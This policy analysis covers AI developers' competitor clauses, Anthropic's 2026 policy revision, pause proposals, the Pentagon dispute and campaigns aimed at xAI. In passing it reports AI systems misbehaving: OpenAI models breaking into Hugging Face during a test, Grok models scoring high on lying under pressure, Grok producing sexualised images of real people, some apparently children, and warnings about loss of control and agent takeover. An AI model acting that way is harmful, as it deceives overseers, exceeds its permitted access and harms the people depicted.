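Developers can also weaken their safeguards to match one another, and several safety frameworks explicitly allow this through a *competitor clause*, a provision that ties the developer's safeguards to what its competitors do. Most of these clauses let a developer weaken its safeguards if a rival's are weaker. Anthropic's current policy also has one that commits the company to matching a rival's better safeguard.

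### What the clauses allow

The idea of making commitments depend on competitors is as old as the frameworks. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky quotes METR's 2023 proposal, which advised developers to keep some flexibility so that cautious companies would not slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. Under the proposal, a developer could continue past its own limits if it had tried everything else, including lobbying for regulation, but it would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

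Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief, found some version of the idea in at least six companies' frameworks, including Microsoft's and Amazon's. These are the versions at the other four:

| Developer and date | What would trigger the clause | What the developer could then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe | Loosen its restrictions, in consultation with governments |
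| Anthropic, October 2024 | Another developer reaches a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards, while admitting the overall risk and pressing the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | Decline to adopt its own |
| Meta, February 2025 | A catastrophe could happen without Meta's model | Treat the model as below the "critical" threshold |
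| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer has a "High" or "Critical" model without comparable safeguards | Lower its own safeguards, on several conditions |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models with similar abilities have weaker security | Lower its security level |

OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. To lower its safeguards, the company must rigorously confirm what its rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the rival and share information to prove it. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared.

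Google DeepMind removed its broadest wording after seven months, but it still wrote in its framework that its security recommendations would have limited social value unless the whole field applied them.

Meta classed a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Once a rival released an equally capable model, Meta's could therefore fall below the threshold without Meta announcing anything or formally lowering a safeguard. Williams and colleagues couldn't tell how Meta applied this definition in practice.

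These clauses could lead developers to lower their safeguards toward those of a weaker competitor. Suppose three developers have safeguards worth 80 out of 100, and a fourth releases an equally capable model with safeguards worth 20. Under a clause like OpenAI's, each of the three could drop to 21 if it judged that doing so added little to the overall risk. If all three did, the average would fall from 65 to about 21, even though they had all promised to keep stronger safeguards than the weakest developer.

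The fourth developer has this effect only if its models are capable enough to reach the others' thresholds. A careless developer whose models are a year behind doesn't give its rivals grounds for weakening their safeguards. Persuading a capable developer that lags on safeguards to adopt them therefore has a second benefit, which is that it removes the other developers' grounds for weakening theirs. The bargaining models leave out this benefit, which is a reason to press such developers first.

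### Whether one company's safeguards make a difference

Anthropic and OpenAI both defend their clauses by pointing to the total risk. If a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, a developer that refuses to help bears the cost of its safeguards and may save nobody.

A dispute in early 2026 shows why developers find this persuasive. Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Defense Department cut its use of Claude. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics think the deal allows broad military use, including surveillance. Anthropic's refusal did not keep AI out of those networks, but it helped the company with consumers, who made Claude the most downloaded app in Apple's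 store within days.

Williams and colleagues doubt that developers can apply the total-risk argument reliably. A developer would have to know how dangerous its rival's model is and how good the rival's safeguards are. In May 2025 Anthropic could not say for certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, and it would know much less about someone else's model. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and others may not be visible in a model's behavior. A company under commercial pressure is also likely to misjudge these risks in its own favor.

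Even with perfect information, a second unprotected model can add to the harm:

- **Misuse.** Criminals may not know which model is the least protected, or may find it awkward to switch. They can also combine two models with different strengths.
- **Accidents.** If a chatbot gives one user in a million dangerous medical advice, a second chatbot with the same fault and as many users doubles the number of people harmed.
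- **Loss of control.** If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is about 2%.

Small reductions in safeguards also add up. If six developers each make a change that raises the total risk by 5%, which each considers negligible, the increases compound to 34%.

The companies' argument is strongest when the rival's model is open and really is as capable, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. The European Union's code of practice appears to let developers consider open models when deciding how well to protect their own weights. The argument is much weaker for accidents and loss of control, and when the rival's model is closed, because its developer can still add safeguards after release.

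The clauses may also expose developers to lawsuits. A company that installs a safeguard and later removes it because a rival has no such safeguard would struggle to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues point out that some courts hold every contributor to a harm responsible, even if the harm would have happened without that contributor. A campaigner who wants to deter a developer from using its clause could therefore make sure that the original reasons for the safeguard are on record.

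### Anthropic's 2026 revision

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its framework around the problem these clauses had treated as an exception. The new policy drops the company's commitment to pause development and release if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

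The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's own commitments include keeping its existing safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, publishing Risk Reports, and maintaining a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding goals on which it will grade itself. The industry-wide recommendations are stricter. They include security good enough to stop governments from stealing a model's weights, which the old policy presented as a requirement for Anthropic itself.

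If Anthropic decides to go ahead with a risky model largely because other companies' models are risky too, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the board, must both approve the Risk Report. The report must also compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors' and describe what the company has done to encourage regulation.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* retains three further promises that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

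| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
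| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could introduce at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match or beat it, though not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic's promises to delay do not cover the situation that worries campaigners most, in which one careless competitor is close behind. In that case Anthropic is not clearly ahead, and its competitors do not all have strong safeguards, so neither promise applies. If there are four competitors and each has an independent 80% chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all four do is only 41%. Anthropic could still choose to pause, and it added in April that it would "strongly consider" doing so in other cases, but it has not committed to it.

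GovAI points out that Anthropic's old policy was already conditional. It started with strong future safeguards, but its competitor clause let Anthropic weaken them if rivals didn't have them. Under the new policy, Anthropic starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

This matters a great deal when nobody knows what the rivals are doing, which Williams and colleagues think will be most of the time. Without evidence about competitors, the old policy kept the strong safeguards in place, but the new one leaves them out.

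### The argument over the dropped pause

Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a unilateral pause would probably have achieved very little, because some companies not far behind Anthropic would have treated it as an opportunity. Governments might not have taken it as a warning, because there is a wide grey zone between being unable to show that a model is safe and being able to show that it is dangerous. Anthropic had been in that zone on biological risk for more than nine months. It had activated its biological safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low, but even a large randomised trial had not produced compelling evidence that the risk was high.

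Karnofsky also thinks the old policy was distorting Anthropic's judgement. Protecting its models from governments would have meant stopping work, possibly for years, so staff were under enormous pressure to find that the models had not reached the relevant threshold. He doesn't believe they made unreasonable decisions, but he expected the pressure to grow. He preferred to change the policy openly rather than abandon it at the last moment, which would have taught other companies that they can drop such commitments when they become inconvenient.

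The critics' main complaint is about trust. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said the change broke a promise that people had relied on when choosing their careers. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it would pause alone, but said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

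Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, accepts much of Karnofsky's account but draws a different conclusion. She writes for the Midas Project, which tracks AI companies' safety policies, and argues that the old policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic. She expects companies that write their own rules to converge on the weakest ones. GovAI's reviewers disliked the revision at first but came to view it more favorably, because they had never thought Anthropic would pause and preferred that it admit this. But they also think a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation than Anthropic was pushing.

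Karnofsky's point about distorted judgement is the most convincing part of his case, because a test is not much use if the people running it can't accept one of the possible results. But Anthropic could have fixed that in other ways, for example by letting outsiders decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. The old commitment was also useful to campaigners, even if Anthropic would never have kept it, because they could hold the company to a specific promise. Now they have to prove something about its competitors first.

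### What other developers changed

By July, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had retreated from their own pledges to pause, much as GovAI had feared. Axios reported that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". Google DeepMind and OpenAI had introduced their competitor clauses about a year before Anthropic's revision, which is evidence against downward matching, even though the retreat looks like it. If Anthropic set an example, it may have been with its broader clause of October 2024, which the other three followed within six months. Even so, the Seoul deadline explains why so many frameworks appeared in February 2025.

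OpenAI may have followed Anthropic in separating its legal commitments from its voluntary policy. Just before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the company's voluntary policy, which Anthropic could then revise without changing its legal commitments. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document for its own legal duties in May 2026, while saying that its original framework remained the foundation of its approach. Both companies were responding to the same laws, so OpenAI may have reached this arrangement independently. Campaigners now have to check which of a developer's two documents contains a given promise.

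In August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its original framework too. By then it had slowed down on its own because of such a policy, which Karnofsky had thought no leading developer would do to any significant degree.

### Calls to slow down together

Early in 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to help build the tools needed to slow development if that ever became necessary. The statement did not commit their companies to slowing down. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories.

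OpenAI then paused some of its work without waiting for other developers to do the same. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, the company cited a July test in which its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking. Four days earlier, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

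Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither company was stopping altogether. It quoted Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety nonprofit, as saying OpenAI would have lost more researchers without the pause. Several senior safety staff had already left.

OpenAI's pause is evidence that competition does not rule out all unilateral restraint. But the pause was partial and followed an embarrassing public failure, so it is weaker evidence that a developer would pause because campaigners asked. Anthropic did not match it at the time, although the two companies have tended to respond to each other on less demanding practices such as whistleblowing policies.

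On 12 September, days after an employee quit over safety, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for a global slowdown (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown*, posted on Slashdot from a New York Times report). He warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed the call (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*), as did Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Amodei later proposed a law to bring about a slowdown.

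OpenAI has since suggested how a joint slowdown might work. Developers would agree on a series of capability limits, and each developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before exceeding the next limit. One measure of progress would be perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. The first check would test how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be or how a developer would pass the check. OpenAI also described its own pause as a competitive disadvantage, which is why it wants other developers to accept the same limits.

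### What would trigger a promise to act "if the others do"

In the threshold model, a developer that promises to pause once all its rivals have paused announces the highest possible threshold. If five developers each make this promise, each waits for the other four and none pauses, even if all five are sincere. Getting the same promise from another developer would not lead any of them to pause.

Campaigners can get around this by asking each developer to sign an agreement that takes effect only when all five have signed, so none has to go first. The developers would also need a way to check each other's compliance, which is why the tools requested in "Pacing the Frontier" could matter more than another statement of support. One developer could still block the agreement by refusing to sign or by insisting that DeepSeek be included. An agreement that needed only four of the five would be easier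 to start, but the four would have to accept that the fifth might gain on them.

Campaigners could also ask a developer to make its promise more precise by naming the competitors it means, the evidence it would accept about them, who would judge that evidence, and by what date. Anthropic's policy refers only to "relevant" developers and leaves the judgement to Anthropic. Campaigners would learn from the answers which rivals they need to win over, and a developer that refuses to answer probably doesn't expect to act on its promise.

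Without those details, a conditional promise is weak evidence that a company would yield easily to pressure. The company risks almost nothing by making one, since it can expect somebody else to refuse. Musk endorsed a slowdown two months after xAI received a failing grade for safety, and the endorsement didn't require him to change anything at xAI. Campaigners can still quote it back to him, and it at least stops the company from arguing that slowing down is a bad idea in itself.

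A trigger based on the developer's own models is more useful, because no rival can block it. OpenAI slowed Astra when it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold in its own framework. The commitment can still fail if the company changes the threshold, as OpenAI may do when it rewrites its framework, but campaigners can see the change and object.

Anthropic's promise to match a better safeguard is the easiest of these commitments to use, since it requires only one competitor to act. An expensive safeguard can still qualify, because the test is how Anthropic's costs compare with the competitor's. OpenAI's new monitoring, for instance, has a computing overhead of about 20% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). If campaigners could show that it catches dangerous behaviour that Anthropic's monitoring misses, and that Anthropic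 could run it for about the same cost, the promise would require Anthropic to make a significant effort to match it. To use the promise, campaigners would first have to get one of Anthropic's rivals to adopt the safeguard and publish its cost and effectiveness.

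## Pressing the most reputation-sensitive developer first

A leader-first campaign needs a developer that will make concessions to protect its reputation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the usual candidates, and all three have faced enough pressure since 2025 that their responses can be compared.

### Judging how much a developer cares about its reputation

Four things are worth checking:

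- what the company has promised publicly, because critics can hold it to a specific promise;
- how much its sales and hiring depend on trust;
- whether its staff criticise it openly, and whether they have ever changed its mind;
- whether it answers outside critics, and whether it changes anything when it does.

The first two show what a company could lose, but its record with staff and critics is better evidence of what it will do.

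Anthropic has promised the most. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company's stock market filing lists the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a business risk. After the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, more than 100 business customers contacted it to express doubts about continuing, according to a company lawyer Metz quoted for Bloomberg News. But those customers were reacting to a fight with the government, and a protest over safety testing might not worry them.

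Anthropic usually responds to its critics but doesn't always do what they ask. It published at least part of the whistleblowing policy that AIWI had asked for, but it did not restore its pause commitment.

OpenAI has a weaker reputation for safety than Anthropic, but it often claims the same principles, which invites comparison. Its chatbot users can leave quickly. When it signed a military contract in February 2026 that many users disliked, it changed the contract within days. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and that at least one senior employee resigned.

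Google DeepMind's staff used to have influence over its owner. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Tom's Hardware reports that Google let the contract lapse. Google then pledged not to develop AI for weapons, but dropped the pledge in February 2025. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Fortune that the company had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Layoffs have also made staff more cautious.

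On this record, OpenAI is the most likely of the three to give in when a demand is easy to meet and its users care about it. Anthropic gives in mainly to demands that fit what it already says it believes. Google DeepMind looks the hardest to move, even though many of its employees agree with the campaigners. These judgements rest on a handful of episodes, and a different demand could easily change the order.

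### Campaigns for safety reports and pauses

| Campaign | Main demand | Tactics | Known response |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI against Google DeepMind, 2025 | A timetable for future safety reports, and clarity about government testing | Protest in London; letter from 60 lawmakers | Google had published the missing report before the protest, without naming its outside testers |
| Hunger strike at Anthropic, September 2025 | An immediate halt to frontier development | Fast outside the offices; letter to Amodei | No immediate reply |
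| Hunger strike at Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A promise to release no new frontier models if rivals promised the same | Fast outside the offices | No immediate reply; its chief executive later expressed support for a joint pause |
| "Freeze AI Now" at OpenAI, October 2026 | A freeze on rapid AI development, and new laws | Rally, as part of a nationwide protest | None known |
| Protest at Anthropic, November 2026 | A ban on AI systems that improve themselves | About 100 people; some blocked the entrance | None known |

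The campaign against Google DeepMind had the most modest demand and the best-documented result. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most advanced model, without a report on its safety tests. On 9 April, Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that this appeared to break promises Google had made to governments. A week later Google published a short report called a model card, which did not mention outside testing. On 28 April Google added that "third party external testers" had taken part. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* sets out these dates and notes that, in its reports through June, Google still did not name the testers or say whether governments were among them.

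PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, then held what it called its biggest protest yet, outside Google DeepMind's London office, and asked its British members to write to their MPs. On 29 August it released a letter in which 60 lawmakers accused the company of violating its Seoul commitments. TIME reported that the signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary. The lawmakers asked for a specific timetable for safety reports on all future models, according to MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025).

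Google made both documented changes before the protest and the letter, so PauseAI's campaign can't have caused them. The press may have, but Google had labelled the March release "experimental" and published the model card with the next version, called a "preview", so it may have planned to publish then anyway. The addition on 28 April is more likely to have been a response to criticism, because Google had no new version to release that day, but it was a very small concession. PauseAI clearly got 60 lawmakers to treat a voluntary promise as one that Google had to keep, which could make the next late report more damaging to Google.

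The two hunger strikers wanted much more. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported that Guido Reichstadter, outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, called on the company's managers and staff to stop immediately. Days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began a fast outside Google DeepMind in London and asked its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to promise to stop releasing frontier models if the other leading developers did the same. Neither company replied at first, according to Particle.news' *Hunger Strikes at Anthropic and DeepMind Push for Coordinated Pause*.

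By the middle of 2026, Hassabis had said that he would support a pause, which is close to what Trazzi had asked for. The hunger strike may not have been the reason, since Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause at about the same time, and nobody had fasted outside OpenAI. Hassabis also gave up almost nothing by agreeing. The Future of Life Institute found that every such statement depended on many companies in several countries stopping together, and that none defined what would trigger a pause or end it.

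The protests of 2026 were larger, and their demands were no easier for developers to meet. In July, hundreds of people marched from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter, 2026, *Photos*). The October rally at OpenAI was also aimed at Congress (KQED, 2026, *‘Freeze AI Now’*). On 19 November, the day Anthropic went public, around a hundred people stood in the rain outside its offices, according to AFP's *‘We don’t want to die’* (2026). Police arrested four of them, including Reichstadter (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*). The protesters drew on Anthropic's own filing, in which the company had warned investors that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence.

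No developer is known to have changed a practice because of these three protests. This fits the bargaining model, because the demand would cost a developer most of its future revenue, while a hundred protesters can threaten only a day of bad press. Even without winning a concession that rivals could then match, the protests may still recruit members or persuade legislators, which are sensible aims.

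### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic took a very costly stand in February 2026, and its rivals' responses are a test of whether such an example spreads.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The contract barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February, he gave Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, three days to accept.

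Hegseth threatened to cancel the contract, invoke a Cold War law to force Anthropic to remove its safeguards, or label the company a "supply chain risk". The label would keep military contractors from using Claude, and governments normally reserve such treatment for firms from hostile countries, such as Huawei. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused on 26 February. He argued that AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that the law had not caught up with what AI could do with the personal data that agencies can already buy.

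The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the label (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026)). The Pentagon later ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days.

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In August a judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation and blocked the government-wide ban. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to do so, but it had not decided as of 20 November. Anthropic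 has lost the contract and is still shut out of Pentagon work.

Anthropic's executives told the court that they expected to lose more than $150 million a year in Pentagon revenue immediately, and that over half a billion dollars of public-sector business was at risk if contractors left too (The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*). Anthropic had a reason to choose high estimates, because it was trying to persuade a judge that the matter was urgent. Even a fraction of these losses would far exceed any penalty a campaign group could impose.

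### How customers reacted

Consumers sided with Anthropic, at least for a weekend. On 28 February, the day after OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT at almost four times the previous day's rate and one-star reviews rose nearly ninefold, according to Sensor Tower estimates cited in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). Claude, ranked 124th a month earlier, became the most downloaded iPhone app in America. quitGPT, an Instagram account promoting a boycott, gained about 10,000 followers (Axios, *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, 2026).

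These figures make the boycott look more damaging than it was. ChatGPT's daily American users were only 2% below the previous week's level, and its mobile audience was about 60 times as large as Claude's. If 1% of ChatGPT's users had moved to Claude, OpenAI would hardly have noticed, but Claude's audience would have grown by 60%. A consumer campaign can therefore reward a small leader much more than it punishes a large follower. This helps campaigners compensate Anthropic for its costly stand, but it gives OpenAI less reason to take the same stand.

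### How OpenAI, xAI and Google reacted

None of Anthropic's main American rivals refused the Pentagon's terms.

xAI had already accepted them before Anthropic's deadline, including for some classified work, as Nolan (2026), in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*, reported. There is no sign that Anthropic's refusal made it reconsider.

The day before OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon, Altman told staff that the company would push for the same limits as Anthropic. The contract excerpt in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) permits "all lawful purposes" but adds restrictions. The restriction on autonomous weapons applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it seems to add little to the Pentagon's existing rules. OpenAI replies that forbidden uses would be impractical because it runs its models only in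 the cloud, keeps control of its safeguards and has its own engineers involved. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* calls OpenAI's claims about surveillance "misleading at best", and The Intercept (2026) objected that the public has no way to check them.

On 2 March, after a weekend of criticism, OpenAI announced an amendment. The contract now bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data that the government buys. Amodei had described this data-purchase loophole four days earlier. The amendment is some of the best evidence that one developer's stand changed what another did, since it followed quickly and addressed the same specific problem. Angry users and employees probably supplied most of the pressure, but Anthropic had given them something to compare the contract with.

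In April, more than 560 Google employees, many of them from Google DeepMind, signed a letter asking the company's chief executive to refuse classified military work. Hours later, news broke that Google had signed a deal with the Pentagon for "any lawful government purpose" (The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*). The contract says that Google's AI "should not be used for" mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but legal experts told Fortune that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, concluded that Google must also remove any technical safeguard that prevents a lawful use. The letter eventually had about a thousand signatures, and Google told its staff that it was proud to work with the military.

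Google withdrew from a $100 million contest to build drone swarms. It officially cited a lack of resources, but Tom's Hardware reports that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review. Google may therefore still have exercised some restraint, but in a way that rivals could not see or match.

Anthropic won more support from its rivals' employees than from their managers. Before the deadline, more than 330 people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their employers to take the same position. They wrote that the Pentagon's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". Visibility matters in the threshold model for the same reason, and the signatories were trying to make their employers the second and third adopters before Anthropic, the first, was punished. Dozens of researchers from OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean,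 later supported Anthropic in court (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*). Google still signed its deal the following month.

The result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that one developer's sacrifice will by itself lead others to follow, but the test was unusually harsh because the government was punishing the behaviour that rivals would have had to copy. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the demands "or risk being designated a national security threat" (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)). A developer does not face that risk when it copies a better testing policy.

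The Pentagon seems to have succeeded by attacking a hard target to frighten other companies. It made a demand, set a deadline and punished the company that refused, and within months Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar terms. Fortune notes that Google can defend its deal by saying that nearly everyone else has signed and that refusing would be legally and commercially risky. Campaigners can't easily copy this strategy because they have nothing like the Pentagon's power to punish.

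### Objections to starting with the leader

Critics of the leader-first plan say that it punishes the company that has behaved best. If campaigners attack Anthropic while xAI does less and faces no criticism, other developers may conclude that good practices only attract trouble. This objection has considerable merit, and research on boycotts suggests that companies are right to worry. But a group can press a leader without attacking it. The rush to download Claude was a valuable reward for Anthropic, and a campaign could offer something similar by promising to recommend the first developer that lets outsiders test its models before release. The best grade in the industry is only a C+, so campaigners can still ask the leader for many improvements.

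Companies that concede easily may also learn to act tough if conceding brings them more demands. The egg campaigners dealt with this partly by negotiating in private first, which let a company announce the change as its own idea. AI campaigners could do the same, but a quiet concession is less useful for pressing rivals, who can say the company would have made the change anyway. A reasonable compromise is to keep the negotiation private but insist that the new practice, its cost and its results be public.

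The plan might also cause Anthropic to lose its lead, which would reduce its influence over both its rivals and the government. In the Pentagon dispute, a competitor took over the work within hours, though Anthropic survived the loss well enough to go public successfully nine months later. The danger is small when the demand is easy to meet, such as publishing a safety report on the day of release. A group that wants a delay should probably press several developers at once.

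The hardest objection to answer is that a small concession can end the scrutiny. Google's one line about unnamed testers let it say that outsiders had examined Gemini. OpenAI drew most of the anger over military contracts, and when Google signed weaker terms two months later, a Google researcher told Fortune that the company seemed to be hoping people had moved on. Anthropic may have benefited in the same way. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* pointed out that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in the same week as its stand against the Pentagon. The stand drew far more praise than the retreat drew criticism.

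Even that stand was narrower than the praise for it implied. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic over a reported link between its models and an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran. When asked about such a strike, Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not cross Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

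Campaigners can reduce this danger by writing down, before they start, what would count as full compliance and by what dates, and by publishing what remains undone after each concession. They can still leave a company alone once it has conceded, by promising not to add new demands for a year and only checking every few months that it is doing what it agreed to do.

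## Pressing xAI

A group that prefers to start with the developer that has the weakest practices, rather than the one with the best reputation, would probably choose xAI. Since early 2025, journalists, rival researchers, foreign governments and American attorneys general have pressed the company, and it has given way several times. It often did so late, and in most cases a government was threatening to act or a new law was about to apply.

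### The overdue safety framework

Under the Seoul commitments, xAI had until February 2025 to publish a safety framework. It released an eight-page draft that month, according to a TechCrunch report that appears in 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy*. Gallagher, who writes for the watchdog group the Midas Project, says the draft consisted largely of placeholders. xAI gave itself until 10 May to finish it and missed that deadline too, as the Midas Project pointed out (Çelebi, 2025, *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*).

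The criticism grew in July. Grok had just posted racist and antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI released its next model, Grok 4, without a report on its safety tests. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless" (Fortune, 2025). Another critic had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor, but said "it's not about competition" (Al-Sibai, *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*). The same month, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) urged xAI to strengthen its draft and publish its test results.

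xAI (2025) published its first full framework on 20 August, 102 days after its own deadline. The critics may deserve some of the credit. But European obligations for AI developers had taken effect that month, so the timing can't show which mattered more.

The new framework contained one promise that outsiders could check. xAI would not release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. A week later, according to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that had scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it acts on a user's behalf, as coding models do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit.

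xAI was similarly vague about its safeguards against weapons. It reported that it had filters to stop people from using its models to make biological and chemical weapons. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, a comparison of four developers, complains that xAI explained neither what the filters were nor how well they worked. Google DeepMind disclosed almost as little about its own safeguards, so xAI was not alone in this.

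The next two versions of the framework followed changes in the law. On 30 December, two days before California's SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) issued a version that it said complied with the law. In June 2026 xAI (2026) reorganised the framework around the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice. The company now lists four main dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It promises a full risk assessment at least once a year and says it will release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

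The 2026 version is fuller than the first but harder to enforce. Its rules for accepting a risk refer to thresholds and safety margins without giving numbers, and its section on loss of control contains no limit on lying. Gallagher could show that Grok Code Fast 1 had broken the 2025 rule because that rule included a number. A campaign that asks only for a more complete framework could therefore get a longer document that nobody can show the company has violated.

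### Sexualised images in December 2025 and January 2026

In December 2025, xAI gave all Grok users tools to generate and edit images. People soon found they could post someone's photograph on X and have Grok undress the person in it. Rankin (2026) reports in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* that the tools had caused a global backlash by January and that some images appeared to show children.

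According to the North Carolina Department of Justice, The New York Times counted 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days, of which at least 41% (1.8 million) were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in about ten days, of which roughly 23,000 depicted children. Virginia later used this estimate in its lawsuit (O'Shei, 2026, *State lawsuits target missing guardrails in Grok*).

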